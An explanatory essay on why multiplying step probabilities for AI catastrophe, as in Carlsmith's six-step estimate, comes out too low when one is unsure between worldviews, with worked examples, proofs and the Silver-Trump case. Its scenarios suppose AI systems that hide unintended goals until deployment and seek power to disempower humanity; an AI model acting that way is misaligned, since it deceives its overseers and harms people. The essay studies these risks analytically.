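# How averaging over rival worldviews makes multi-step AI risk estimates too low

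## How AI risk is estimated by multiplying steps

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can work out the chance of one by counting past cases. Researchers who want a number often break the catastrophe into steps that must all come true, give each step a probability, and multiply. The product, called a conjunctive estimate, shrinks quickly as steps are added. For example, six steps at 60% each give less than 5%. The probabilities are judgements, and the person making them is often undecided between quite different pictures of how AI works and how society will respond to it. People who study these estimates disagree about whether multiplying still gives a sensible result in that situation. This disagreement matters because some of the best-known low estimates of AI risk come from this procedure.

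### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good example of the method because he wrote out every step, every number and most of his reasons. Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, worried that people will build AI systems that can plan, that power will be useful to these systems for almost any goal they have, and that humans will lose control of them. He asked how likely this is to end in an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and he thought almost any unintended, permanent loss of human power to AI would too.

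| What must happen by 2070 | Probability, given all the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would gain them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
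| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

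He put 80% on the incentives step because he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the things people want AI to do. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs do those jobs well enough.

Carlsmith found the difficulty of alignment harder to judge. An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues what its builders intended, and he cared mainly about whether it seeks power they did not intend. He raised his estimate because current training methods search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and the builders neither control nor understand the resulting objectives directly. But he also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that companies facing regulators and lawsuits would hesitate to deploy a system they had doubts about, so he settled on 40%.

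A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thought there was a very big gap between that and disempowering everyone, particularly if AI improves slowly enough for people to react, so his estimate for disempowerment drops back to 40%.

He asked readers to treat all of this as tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind, and when he tried low-end and high-end values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, in a note without new figures for the individual steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology the leading AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying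 humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not calculated from the six steps, so it is only loosely comparable with the original 5%.

Other current estimates are just as hard to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Harford (2026), who quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)*, is somewhat sceptical of the whole exercise. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports survey answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. These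 estimates are also for different events. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

Most of these are overall judgements, without a list of steps that a reader could check. Others have since followed Carlsmith's approach. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a blogger describes assigning probabilities to 11 separate claims and getting about 37.5%. The blogger thought this was far too high and lowered it to 3.38% to account for biases and factors outside the model, but reconsidered a year later and raised it to 17.42%.

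### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Each of Carlsmith's percentages is a conditional probability, meaning the probability that a step happens assuming all the earlier steps have happened. This can differ from the step's ordinary probability, which doesn't assume that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose that over 100 days in some town it rains on 30 mornings and 30 afternoons. If morning rain had no bearing on afternoon rain, we would expect both on 30% of 30% of the days, or 9 days. Events like that are independent, which means that learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. But a wet morning often means that a large weather system is passing over, so suppose that 24 of the 30 wet mornings are followed by wet afternoons. The probability of afternoon rain given morning rain is then 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the probability of rain at both times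 is 30% × 80% = 24%. Multiplying 30% by 30% would give 9%, less than half the correct figure.

The rule at work is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and for three events it becomes

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is the chain rule. It holds for any events, whether or not they are independent, and it extends to six steps. When events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), so multiplying the plain probabilities gives the right answer. The events in the rain example are positively dependent, which means that learning that one happened makes the other more likely, so multiplying their plain probabilities gives a product that is too small.

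So Carlsmith's formula is correct, because he made every step after the first conditional on the ones before it. His 65% is the probability of a trillion dollars of damage given that the powerful systems exist, the incentives to deploy them are strong and safe versions are much harder to build. Multiplying it by his probabilities for those three conditions gives 13.5%, the chance as of 2021 that all three hold and the damage occurs.

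An appendix to his report has a small example of conditioning in practice. Carlsmith ran the argument again with three steps in place of six, leaving out the one about incentives, and his probability that alignment is the harder path fell from 40% to 35%. His explanation was that where nobody has a strong reason to build these systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look worth deploying. A little arithmetic recovers the number he must have had in mind for that world. He gave strong incentives 80%, and 80% of 40% is 32%, so the remaining 20% of cases have to supply 3 percentage points, which means a probability of about 15% in each. Learning that incentives are strong, in other words, takes the alignment figure from 35% to 40%, and learning that they are weak takes it down to 15%. (The shorter version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20%, and also comes to about 5%.)

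A link that connects most of the steps at once is harder to keep track of than this one, which connects two neighbouring steps.

### Worldviews

In the rain example, the weather system links the morning and the afternoon by making both wet. A worldview links the steps in estimates of AI risk in a similar way. Here, a worldview is a general picture of AI and society that bears on many steps at once, and a person can hold one without ever having written it down. One *Summary* of a shorter essay by Carlsmith on the same subject recommends reading the essay as "an explanation of the worldview in which the risk is high".

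Someone with a pessimistic worldview might believe that training rewards AI systems for looking good on tests, so some of them will end up with goals nobody wanted and know to hide them until after deployment. They might also expect capabilities to rise sharply within months once AI does most of the work of improving AI (a "fast takeoff"), leaving little time to learn from mistakes. And they might think companies and governments are racing each other, and that whoever spends extra on safety falls behind. This person will think alignment is hard, and will also expect a misaligned system to do serious damage and the damage to get out of hand, so the same few beliefs raise three of Carlsmith's numbers.

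In an optimistic worldview, AI improves gradually, and training against bad behaviour mostly works. Where it fails, it fails early, in systems too weak to do much harm, and people respond with product recalls, laws and perhaps treaties. (Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.) Many valuable jobs need only specialised tools that don't make long-range plans, so the incentives to build systems that do look weaker. Alignment is manageable, trillion-dollar failures are unlikely even if some systems are misaligned, and people would probably correct a failure on that scale before it led to disempowerment.

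Real people do divide roughly along these lines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the "skeptical" group, who were mostly people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The groups worked together to find the questions most likely to change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other. One extreme disagreement about a single step could produce a gap this large, but several moderate disagreements in the same direction produce it more easily, because multiplication compounds them. The fivefold gap between the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress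 is a milder example of the same effect, with only one background belief varied.

### A person in between

Many people belong to neither camp. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) said he had agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he does not really know how worried he ought to be, and that he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. A natural way for someone this uncertain to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps is to average the probabilities that the worldviews imply for that step, weighted by how much they believe each worldview.

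The table shows this for a person who gives the two worldviews equal weight. The worldviews' figures are made up. Their midpoints match Carlsmith's numbers for the same steps, though he did not derive them from a pair of worldviews.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Pessimistic worldview | Optimistic worldview | Half-and-half average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is much harder | 70% | 10% | 40% |
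| Misaligned systems cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| The damage grows into disempowerment | 70% | 10% | 40% |

With unequal weights, the average is closer to the favoured worldview's estimate. A person who gives the optimistic worldview 80% and the pessimistic one 20% would put the probability that alignment is difficult at 80% of 10% plus 20% of 70%, or 22%.

Neither camp would endorse any of the averages in the last column. A pessimist thinks 40% for alignment is far too low, and an optimist thinks it is far too high. It is still a reasonable estimate of that step for an undecided person who hasn't yet learned anything about the others. But multiplying the averages may give the wrong total, because all three rows depend on which worldview is true, and the averages don't reflect that.

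Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks such totals tend to be far too low and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Defenders of the method reply that the total is right as long as each number is conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's were meant to be. They argue that someone who supposes the earlier steps happened should already be leaning towards the worldview that predicted them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates treated the steps as separate uncertainties, each with its own wide range, and got a best estimate of about 1.6%.

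## Why averaging over worldviews makes a product of steps too low

The undecided person's three averages, 40%, 65% and 40%, multiply to 10.4%. But if the pessimistic worldview is true, the chance of all three steps is 70% × 90% × 70%, or about 44%. If the optimistic one is true, it is 10% × 40% × 10%, or 0.4%. Someone who thinks the two worldviews are equally likely should average these two results, which gives about 22%.

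The 22% figure is more than twice as high, and it is the correct one. The person thinks that one of the worldviews is true but doesn't know which, so the probability of catastrophe is the average of the risks under each worldview, weighted by the chance that the worldview is true. Defenders and critics of conjunctive estimates agree on this. The 10.4% comes from averaging each step's probability across the worldviews before multiplying the steps together, whereas the 22% comes from multiplying the steps within each worldview and then averaging the results.

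If both worldviews agreed with Carlsmith on his other three steps, the same change would raise his 5.1% estimate to 11%. The 11% illustrates the size of the effect and doesn't correct his estimate, which he built from conditional probabilities.

### Five steps

For a more extreme example, suppose a catastrophe needs five steps. In the pessimistic worldview each step has a 90% chance, whatever happens with the others, and in the optimistic worldview each has a 10% chance. The person again gives the two worldviews equal weight.

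| | Each step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| If the pessimistic worldview is true | 90% | 59.0% |
| If the optimistic worldview is true | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 29.5% |

The person's average for every step is 50%, and five of those multiply to 3.1%. The real total is 29.5%, more than nine times as much. (Rewriting the steps as a chain of conditional probabilities also gives 29.5%, if the later ones rise as they should.)

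The 3.1% would be right if a new coin flip before each step decided which worldview applied to it. Five flips can come out in 32 ways, and only one of them puts all five steps under the pessimistic worldview. Most of the others are mixtures in which, for example, AI is dangerous for two steps and harmless for the next three. But the person is uncertain about which one worldview applies to all five steps, as if a single coin had already landed. There is a 50% chance that all five fall under the pessimistic worldview, and nearly all of the risk comes from that case.

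### The formula for two steps

With two steps, we can say exactly how large the error is. Call the probabilities of the steps in a given worldview p and q. In each worldview, p equals its average over all the worldviews plus some deviation a, and q equals its average plus some deviation b. Multiplying these out gives

pq = (average p × average q) + (average p × b) + (average q × a) + ab.

Now average both sides over the worldviews, using the person's weights. Deviations from an average always average out to zero, so the two middle terms disappear, leaving

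average of pq = (average p × average q) + average of ab.

The last term is the covariance of p and q. It is positive if the worldviews that make one step more likely than average tend to do the same for the other step. In the 90% and 10% example, both deviations are +0.4 in the pessimistic worldview and −0.4 in the optimistic one, so ab is 0.16 in each worldview. The product of the two steps' averages is 25%, and adding the covariance of 16 percentage points gives 41%. Multiplying the steps within each worldview gives 81% and 1%, which also average to 41%.

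When there are only two worldviews, with weights w and 1 − w, the covariance simplifies to

w × (1 − w) × (difference in p) × (difference in q).

There is no error if the worldviews agree about either step, or if the person is certain which worldview is true. The error in percentage points is largest when the weights are equal, but the error relative to the estimate can be larger for someone who leans towards optimism. A person who gives the pessimistic worldview a 20% weight has an average of 26% for each step, and 26% × 26% is 6.8%. The correct total is 17%, or 2.5 times as much. With equal weights, the correct total was about 1.6 times the product.

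The same formula comes up in nuclear engineering. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same make to fail. An analyst who doesn't know whether such valves fail 1% or 3% of the time might use 2% for each and get 0.04% for both. But the two valves share the same true rate, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 0.09%. The average of those is 0.05%, which is a quarter higher. Engineers call this a state-of-knowledge correlation, and guidance from EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, covers how to handle it. In a conference talk, Deng (2018) noted that using the mean values gives about the same answer as a full simulation that leaves this correlation out.

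The valves in this example may have no physical effect on each other, but not knowing one fact that bears on both is enough to link them in the analyst's estimate. Similarly, two steps towards an AI catastrophe can be linked in a person's estimate without either causing the other.

### More than two steps

With three or more steps, the product of averages is guaranteed not to exceed the average of products if ordering the worldviews from lowest to highest probability gives the same order for every step, allowing for ties. It is strictly lower if the worldviews also disagree about at least two steps and none of the steps is impossible.

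This is a version of an inequality that P. L. Chebyshev established in 1882, according to Bityutskov's *Chebyshev inequality*. Zucca (2008) proved a form that allows any number of steps and unequal weights in *An Inequality for Correlated Measurable Functions*.

The proof starts with two steps and compares the worldviews in pairs. If one worldview has a higher p than another, the condition requires its q to be at least as high, so the difference in p times the difference in q can't be negative. The covariance is the sum of these products over all pairs, each multiplied by the two worldviews' weights, so it can't be negative either.

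To add another step, treat the first two as a single step, "both happen", whose probability is pq. Since p and q go up in the same order and neither is ever negative, pq goes up in that order as well. The two-step result therefore applies to the combined step and the new one. If r is the new step's probability,

average of pqr ≥ average of pq × average r ≥ average p × average q × average r.

By the same reasoning, each additional step on which the worldviews disagree increases the ratio between the two totals. The table shows this for the 90% and 10% worldviews, weighted equally.

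| Number of steps | Product of averages | Average of products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 32.8% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 9.4 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 179 |

Each additional step halves the product of averages but reduces the average of products by only about a tenth, because almost all of the latter average comes from the pessimistic worldview, where the step is 90% likely. The gap in percentage points peaks at four steps and then narrows as both figures approach zero.

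The row for four steps matches a published example. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four things that could save humanity from AI: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, the world bans the research, powerful AI has goals compatible with our survival, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper calculates that an imaginary pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of 65.61%. A moderate optimist who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%.

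Someone who can't decide between the pessimist and the strong optimist would say 50% for any one safeguard on its own, just like the moderate optimist. But this person's estimate of the total risk should be 32.8%, more than five times the moderate optimist's. So two people can give the same answer about every step taken separately and still be right to disagree about the total.

The product can also be too low within a single worldview if one safeguard depends on another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the same paper, points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only helps if that AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, a 50% chance that oversight fails becomes 75% once alignment has failed, and the total rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Allowing for methods that depend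 on a ban as well raises it to about 10.4%. Grossi gets these numbers by treating the unknown possibilities as equally likely, which he acknowledges is controversial, so they only illustrate the direction of the effect. Someone averaging over worldviews has to include such dependencies in each worldview's total first.

The error also occurs when the probability at each stage is high. The review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* argues that even if things have a 90% chance of going wrong at each stage, the chance that they go wrong at every stage is only 59%. A commenter objected that mistakes in those 90% predictions would be correlated. Suppose the 90% is an average, from someone who gives 90% weight to a worldview where every stage is 98% likely to go wrong and 10% weight to one where every stage is 18% likely to. The chance that every stage goes wrong is then 81%. It could never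 exceed 90%, however strongly the stages are correlated, because they can't all go wrong more often than any one of them does.

### Worldviews that don't line up

People's views of AI don't always run along a single scale from optimism to pessimism. Someone might think alignment is hard but governments are competent, or the reverse. In his replies to Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith thought that how easy alignment is seemed largely uncorrelated with how soon powerful AI arrives and how well society responds to it. But he could think of a few things that might link many steps at once, including a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general".

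The product of averages can be too low even if the background questions are unrelated. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1967) defines association, a looser form of positive dependence that doesn't require the worldviews to fall into a single order. Its results imply that the product is never too high if every step's probability rises or stays level as any of several independent background factors increases.

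The next table has two such factors: whether training often gives AI systems hidden goals, and whether companies and governments are careless. All four combinations are equally likely, and the percentages are again made up.

| Hidden goals | Companies and governments | Alignment is much harder | Misaligned systems do serious damage | The damage grows into disempowerment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
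| Common | Careless | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.2% |
| Common | Careful | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Rare | Careless | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8.0% |
| Rare | Careful | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17.0% |

Difficult alignment and growing damage are independent here, so their covariance is zero. But serious damage depends on both background factors, which raises the total to 17%, compared with 12.5% for the product of averages. The error is much smaller than it would be if one factor controlled everything.

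### A floor under the total

The total risk is a sum with one term for each worldview, equal to the chance that the worldview is true times the risk if it is. No term can be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any one of them. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a worldview in which the risk is 70% must put the overall risk at 14% or more, even if they think there is no risk otherwise. This check works whether or not the worldviews that rate one step as likely also rate the other steps as likely.

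In the five-step example, the pessimistic worldview alone contributes 50% × 59.0%, which is almost all of the 29.5%. Someone who reports 3.1% contradicts their own beliefs, and could see this without knowing anything about covariance.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested a similar framing with only two parts, which are whether AI with human-level general abilities arrives by 2070 and how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about the chance of doom if it does. Soares had offered quick estimates of 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, for a total of 77%. Anyone who gives Soares's view a 10% chance of being right therefore has to put the risk at 7.7% or more. Carlsmith's total at the time was 5%, which is consistent with giving Soares's view at most about a 6.5% chance of being right.

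The same division applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to a worldview in which the risk is 20%. That may be reasonable, but it means rejecting the other group's view very confidently, perhaps without noticing.

This check is easy to misuse, because "right" can mean several things. A person might think there is a 20% chance that Soares is right about how hard alignment is, but not accept that the risk would then be 77%, perhaps because they expect people to respond better than Soares predicts. They should then multiply 20% by their own estimate of the risk if alignment is that hard. Carlsmith said in the same exchange that he disliked putting probabilities on probabilities. The check avoids this if each worldview is a claim about AI and society that could turn out true or false.

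### When the product is too high

Suppose there are two steps and two equally weighted worldviews. One worldview implies a 90% chance for the first step and 10% for the second, and the other implies 10% for the first and 90% for the second. Each step averages 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. But the chance that both steps happen is only 9% under either worldview. The covariance is −16 percentage points, which makes the product of the averages almost three times too high.

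Something like this could happen with AI if early accidents lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system built in 2030 can destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops AI development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. If the safeguards had failed in 2030, the first system would have destroyed the city, but the shock might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

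This example uses made-up numbers for two steps: research continues without a ban, and the safeguards then fail against a system able to destroy humanity. If safeguards are weak from the start, early accidents are likely, so research has only a 30% chance of continuing, but the safeguards have a 90% chance of failing if it does. If safeguards are good for now, research has a 90% chance of continuing, and the safeguards then have a 30% chance of failing. The total risk is 27% under both worldviews. Averaging each step across the worldviews gives 60% for each and a product of 36%, which is too high.

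It is hard to say whether the link between early damage and later catastrophe is really negative. Carlsmith told Soares that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before humans got it under control, he could easily imagine research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it unlikely because few AI systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage yet too weak to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste most warnings, as he thought they had wasted the coronavirus pandemic as a warning about dangerous biological research. On Soares's view, serious damage would mostly be a sign that worse is coming, which makes the link positive. Carlsmith had some sympathy for the point about capability, and said he had been considering changing his estimate for disempowerment because of it.

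In other cases the links between steps roughly cancel out. Two more of the imaginary people in *AI Survival Stories* disagree mainly about which safeguard is most promising. An "alignment fan" puts the four chances of failure at 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, for a total of 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan", who has more faith in a ban, puts them at 95%, 70%, 80% and 90%, for a total of 47.9%. Someone split evenly between them should get 34.7%, and multiplying the average chances for each step gives 33.8%. The averaging error can therefore be small even when two worldviews imply very different totals.

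Checking the steps two at a time isn't enough to establish which way the error goes. One counterexample has three steps and seven worldviews, each of which assigns every step a probability of either 0 or 1. In three worldviews, exactly two steps happen, a different pair in each, and each of these worldviews has a weight of 0.17. In another three, exactly one step happens, a different one in each, and each has a weight of 0.06. In the last, which has a weight of 0.31, no steps happen. Each step then has a 40% chance, because it happens in two of the worldviews weighted 0.17 and one weighted 0.06. Any two steps happen together 17% of the time, which is more than 40% × 40% = 16%, so every pair has a positive covariance. But all three steps never happen together, so the true probability is zero and the product of averages, 6.4%, is too high.

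The sorting condition rules this out. Sorting by the first step puts a worldview where only the first two steps happen above one where only the last two happen, and sorting by the third step reverses their order.

### Uncertainty that isn't shared

Being unsure of the step probabilities doesn't lower the mean risk, though people discussing these estimates online sometimes say it does. They argue that a few low values can pull a product down further than high values can push it up. This is correct for some other ways of summarising the possible totals.

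Suppose again that each of two steps has either a 90% or a 10% chance, but that a separate coin flip sets each one. The four equally likely products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, because independent uncertainties have zero covariance. If one coin flip set both chances, the mean would be 41%. The mean would fall below 25% only if a high chance at one step tended to go with a low chance at the other.

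The median and geometric mean of those four totals are both 9%, well below their mean of 25%. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For a single step, the geometric mean of 90% and 10% is 30%, so for two independent steps it is 30% × 30%, or 9%. For five, it is about 0.24%, while the mean is 3.1%. Low values pull a geometric mean down more than equally distant high values pull it up, and the effect grows with every uncertain step.

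Bates's best estimate of about 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability. Both the simple mean and the median of his results are higher. He has said that there are also reasonable arguments for using simple means, and that any single number hides the spread of possible risks, which he considers more informative. The median is informative, since in the two-coin example a total of 9% or less is three times as likely as one of 81%. But someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, given everything they are unsure about, needs the simple mean. A different rule might make sense for combining several people's estimates.

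### The same error for survival

This arithmetic can make any outcome look too unlikely, whether good or bad. It makes AI risk look too low because people like Carlsmith list the steps to a catastrophe. If they listed the requirements for survival and multiplied those probabilities instead, survival could look too unlikely.

In Soares's example of such a list, humanity might need three things to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that multiplying the requirements for survival can produce a high risk estimate, just as multiplying the steps to catastrophe can produce a low one.

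If those three percentages are averages over worldviews that tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about all three requirements at once, 22.5% is too low for the chance of survival. For example, an optimistic worldview with 90%, 95% and 90% and a pessimistic one with 10%, 55% and 30% have those averages. The chance of survival is 77% in the optimistic worldview and under 2% in the pessimistic one, so the undecided person should put it at about 39%. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 77.5% to about 61%. Carlsmith also objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements, which would lower the risk further.

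The same floor applies to the probability of survival, which limits the risk estimate. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a worldview in which humanity is 99% likely to survive must put survival at 79% or more, so their risk estimate can't exceed about 21%, however bad things look in the other worldviews.

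## The objection that multi-step estimates come out too low

Critics of conjunctive estimates accept the chain rule but doubt that people who list the steps can give them the right probabilities. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky described the mistake as listing several stages on the way to some outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He thought this method could make any event look improbable.

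He used to call it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Someone who has learned to watch for that mistake may find a long list of stages especially convincing, because multiplying the stages' probabilities seems to correct for it.

### Three separate complaints

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people condition too little on the earlier stages. Some don't do it at all, and he thought even those who try may not go far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than being surprised does.

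He also complained that people ignore ways the outcome could happen without every listed stage. And he thought people prefer middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate whatever the subject. A sceptic who wants a low estimate will therefore be tempted to add stages.

Of the three complaints, only the one about conditioning concerns worldviews. The other two would apply even to someone who was certain how AI works. Suppose an event with a 90% chance is split into three parts that each have a 96.5% chance given the ones before. Such a person might still feel that 96.5% sounds too confident, say 80% for each part, and get 51% for the whole, which is far too low.

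Yudkowsky thought the preference for middling probabilities was particularly dangerous for people who have read the research on overconfidence and know that people are often wrong when they say they are 90% sure. One commenter objected that overconfidence is still the more common problem. But someone who is underconfident about each stage ends up overconfident that the outcome won't happen. Lowering the probability of each of six stages from 90% to 80% cuts the probability of the outcome from 53% to 26%.

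Another commenter thought the name "multiple-stage fallacy" was confusing, because it could mean that breaking an event into stages is itself a mistake, or only that people often make mistakes when they do it. Yudkowsky's three complaints support the second reading, although he also said he never reasons this way and doesn't recommend it.

### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was an article by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver argued that Donald Trump had to survive six stages to become the Republican presidential nominee. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to just under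 2%.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance, but his odds on prediction markets were about 75%. According to Arbital, Silver may well have been right to start with a low number. His likely mistake was to imply that even after passing four stages, Trump would have no better than an even chance at each of the last two.

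For example, suppose that in August 2015 someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate and a 90% chance that he is a weak one. A strong candidate would pass each stage with 90% probability, and a weak one with 50% probability.

| Stages passed | Chance that he is strong | Chance of passing the next stage | Chance of nomination | Nomination if every stage stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
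| 0 | 10% | 54% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 17% | 57% | 12% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 61% | 22% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 39% | 66% | 36% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 54% | 72% | 55% | 25% |
| 5 | 68% | 77% | 77% | 50% |

A strong candidate is 1.8 times as likely as a weak one to pass any given stage, so each success multiplies the odds that Trump is strong by 1.8. At the start, this person's probability for any single stage is 54%, close to Silver's 50%. Using 54% for all six stages gives a 2.5% chance of passing them all, but the correct figure is 6.7%. After four successes, the same person thinks Trump is more likely than not to win.

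The model still gives 55% at that point, well short of the markets' 75%. Reaching 75% with the same two kinds of candidate would take a starting weight of about 44% on "strong", which would have made the nomination 24% likely from the beginning. Part of the gap is probably due to what the bettors had learned by March about how Trump passed the four stages, including his margins, his delegate count and the state of his rivals. Someone in August 2015 could only suppose that he had passed them somehow, perhaps narrowly. The right conditional probability at that time was an average over all the ways of passing, so it could have been well below 75%.

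Other routes to the nomination may also explain the gap. Yudkowsky thought they hadn't played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Suppose a candidate with enough delegates is sure of the nomination, and one who falls short has an even chance at the convention. A 50% chance of winning enough delegates then gives a total of 50% + (50% × 50%) = 75%, which matches the markets without anyone having changed their mind about Trump.

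Silver did raise his estimates as the campaign went on. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his list: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% or 13% in early January. Iowa hadn't voted by early January, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and the 50% rule would have given him about 6%.

In his post-mortem, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver said that putting Trump's chances at 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. He mainly blamed his failure to build a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the model and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time. A forecaster who disregarded that data could have reached 2% with a single overall guess, without dividing the question into stages.

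One nomination isn't enough to show whether the method is generally biased. Suppose someone is undecided between 2% and 12% as the right estimate for candidates like Trump. His nomination is six times as likely if 12% is right, which is substantial evidence for the higher estimate. But each similar candidate's loss is slightly more likely if 2% is right, and about 17 losses would cancel out the one win. Losing candidates attract less attention, but Fortune (2016) noted that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier Republican candidates whose campaigns failed.

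Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can be revived by future technology. Kaufman had multiplied around 30 probabilities, and several commenters thought the criticism of him was unfair because they couldn't find the errors. One of them nevertheless defended the point about conditioning. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would get frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that did happen, a good explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people. To allow for this, Kaufman would have had to rethink each later probability in light of everything before it, and the commenter doubted that he had.

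### Soares on Carlsmith's 5%

Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format of the argument.

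If Carlsmith had simply pulled each step's probability towards 50%, his six-step and three-step estimates would have been far apart, but both came to about 5%. The geometric mean of his step probabilities fell from about 61% in the long version to about 36% in the short one, as it should when one step replaces several. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he could have chosen the numbers in one version to agree with the other.

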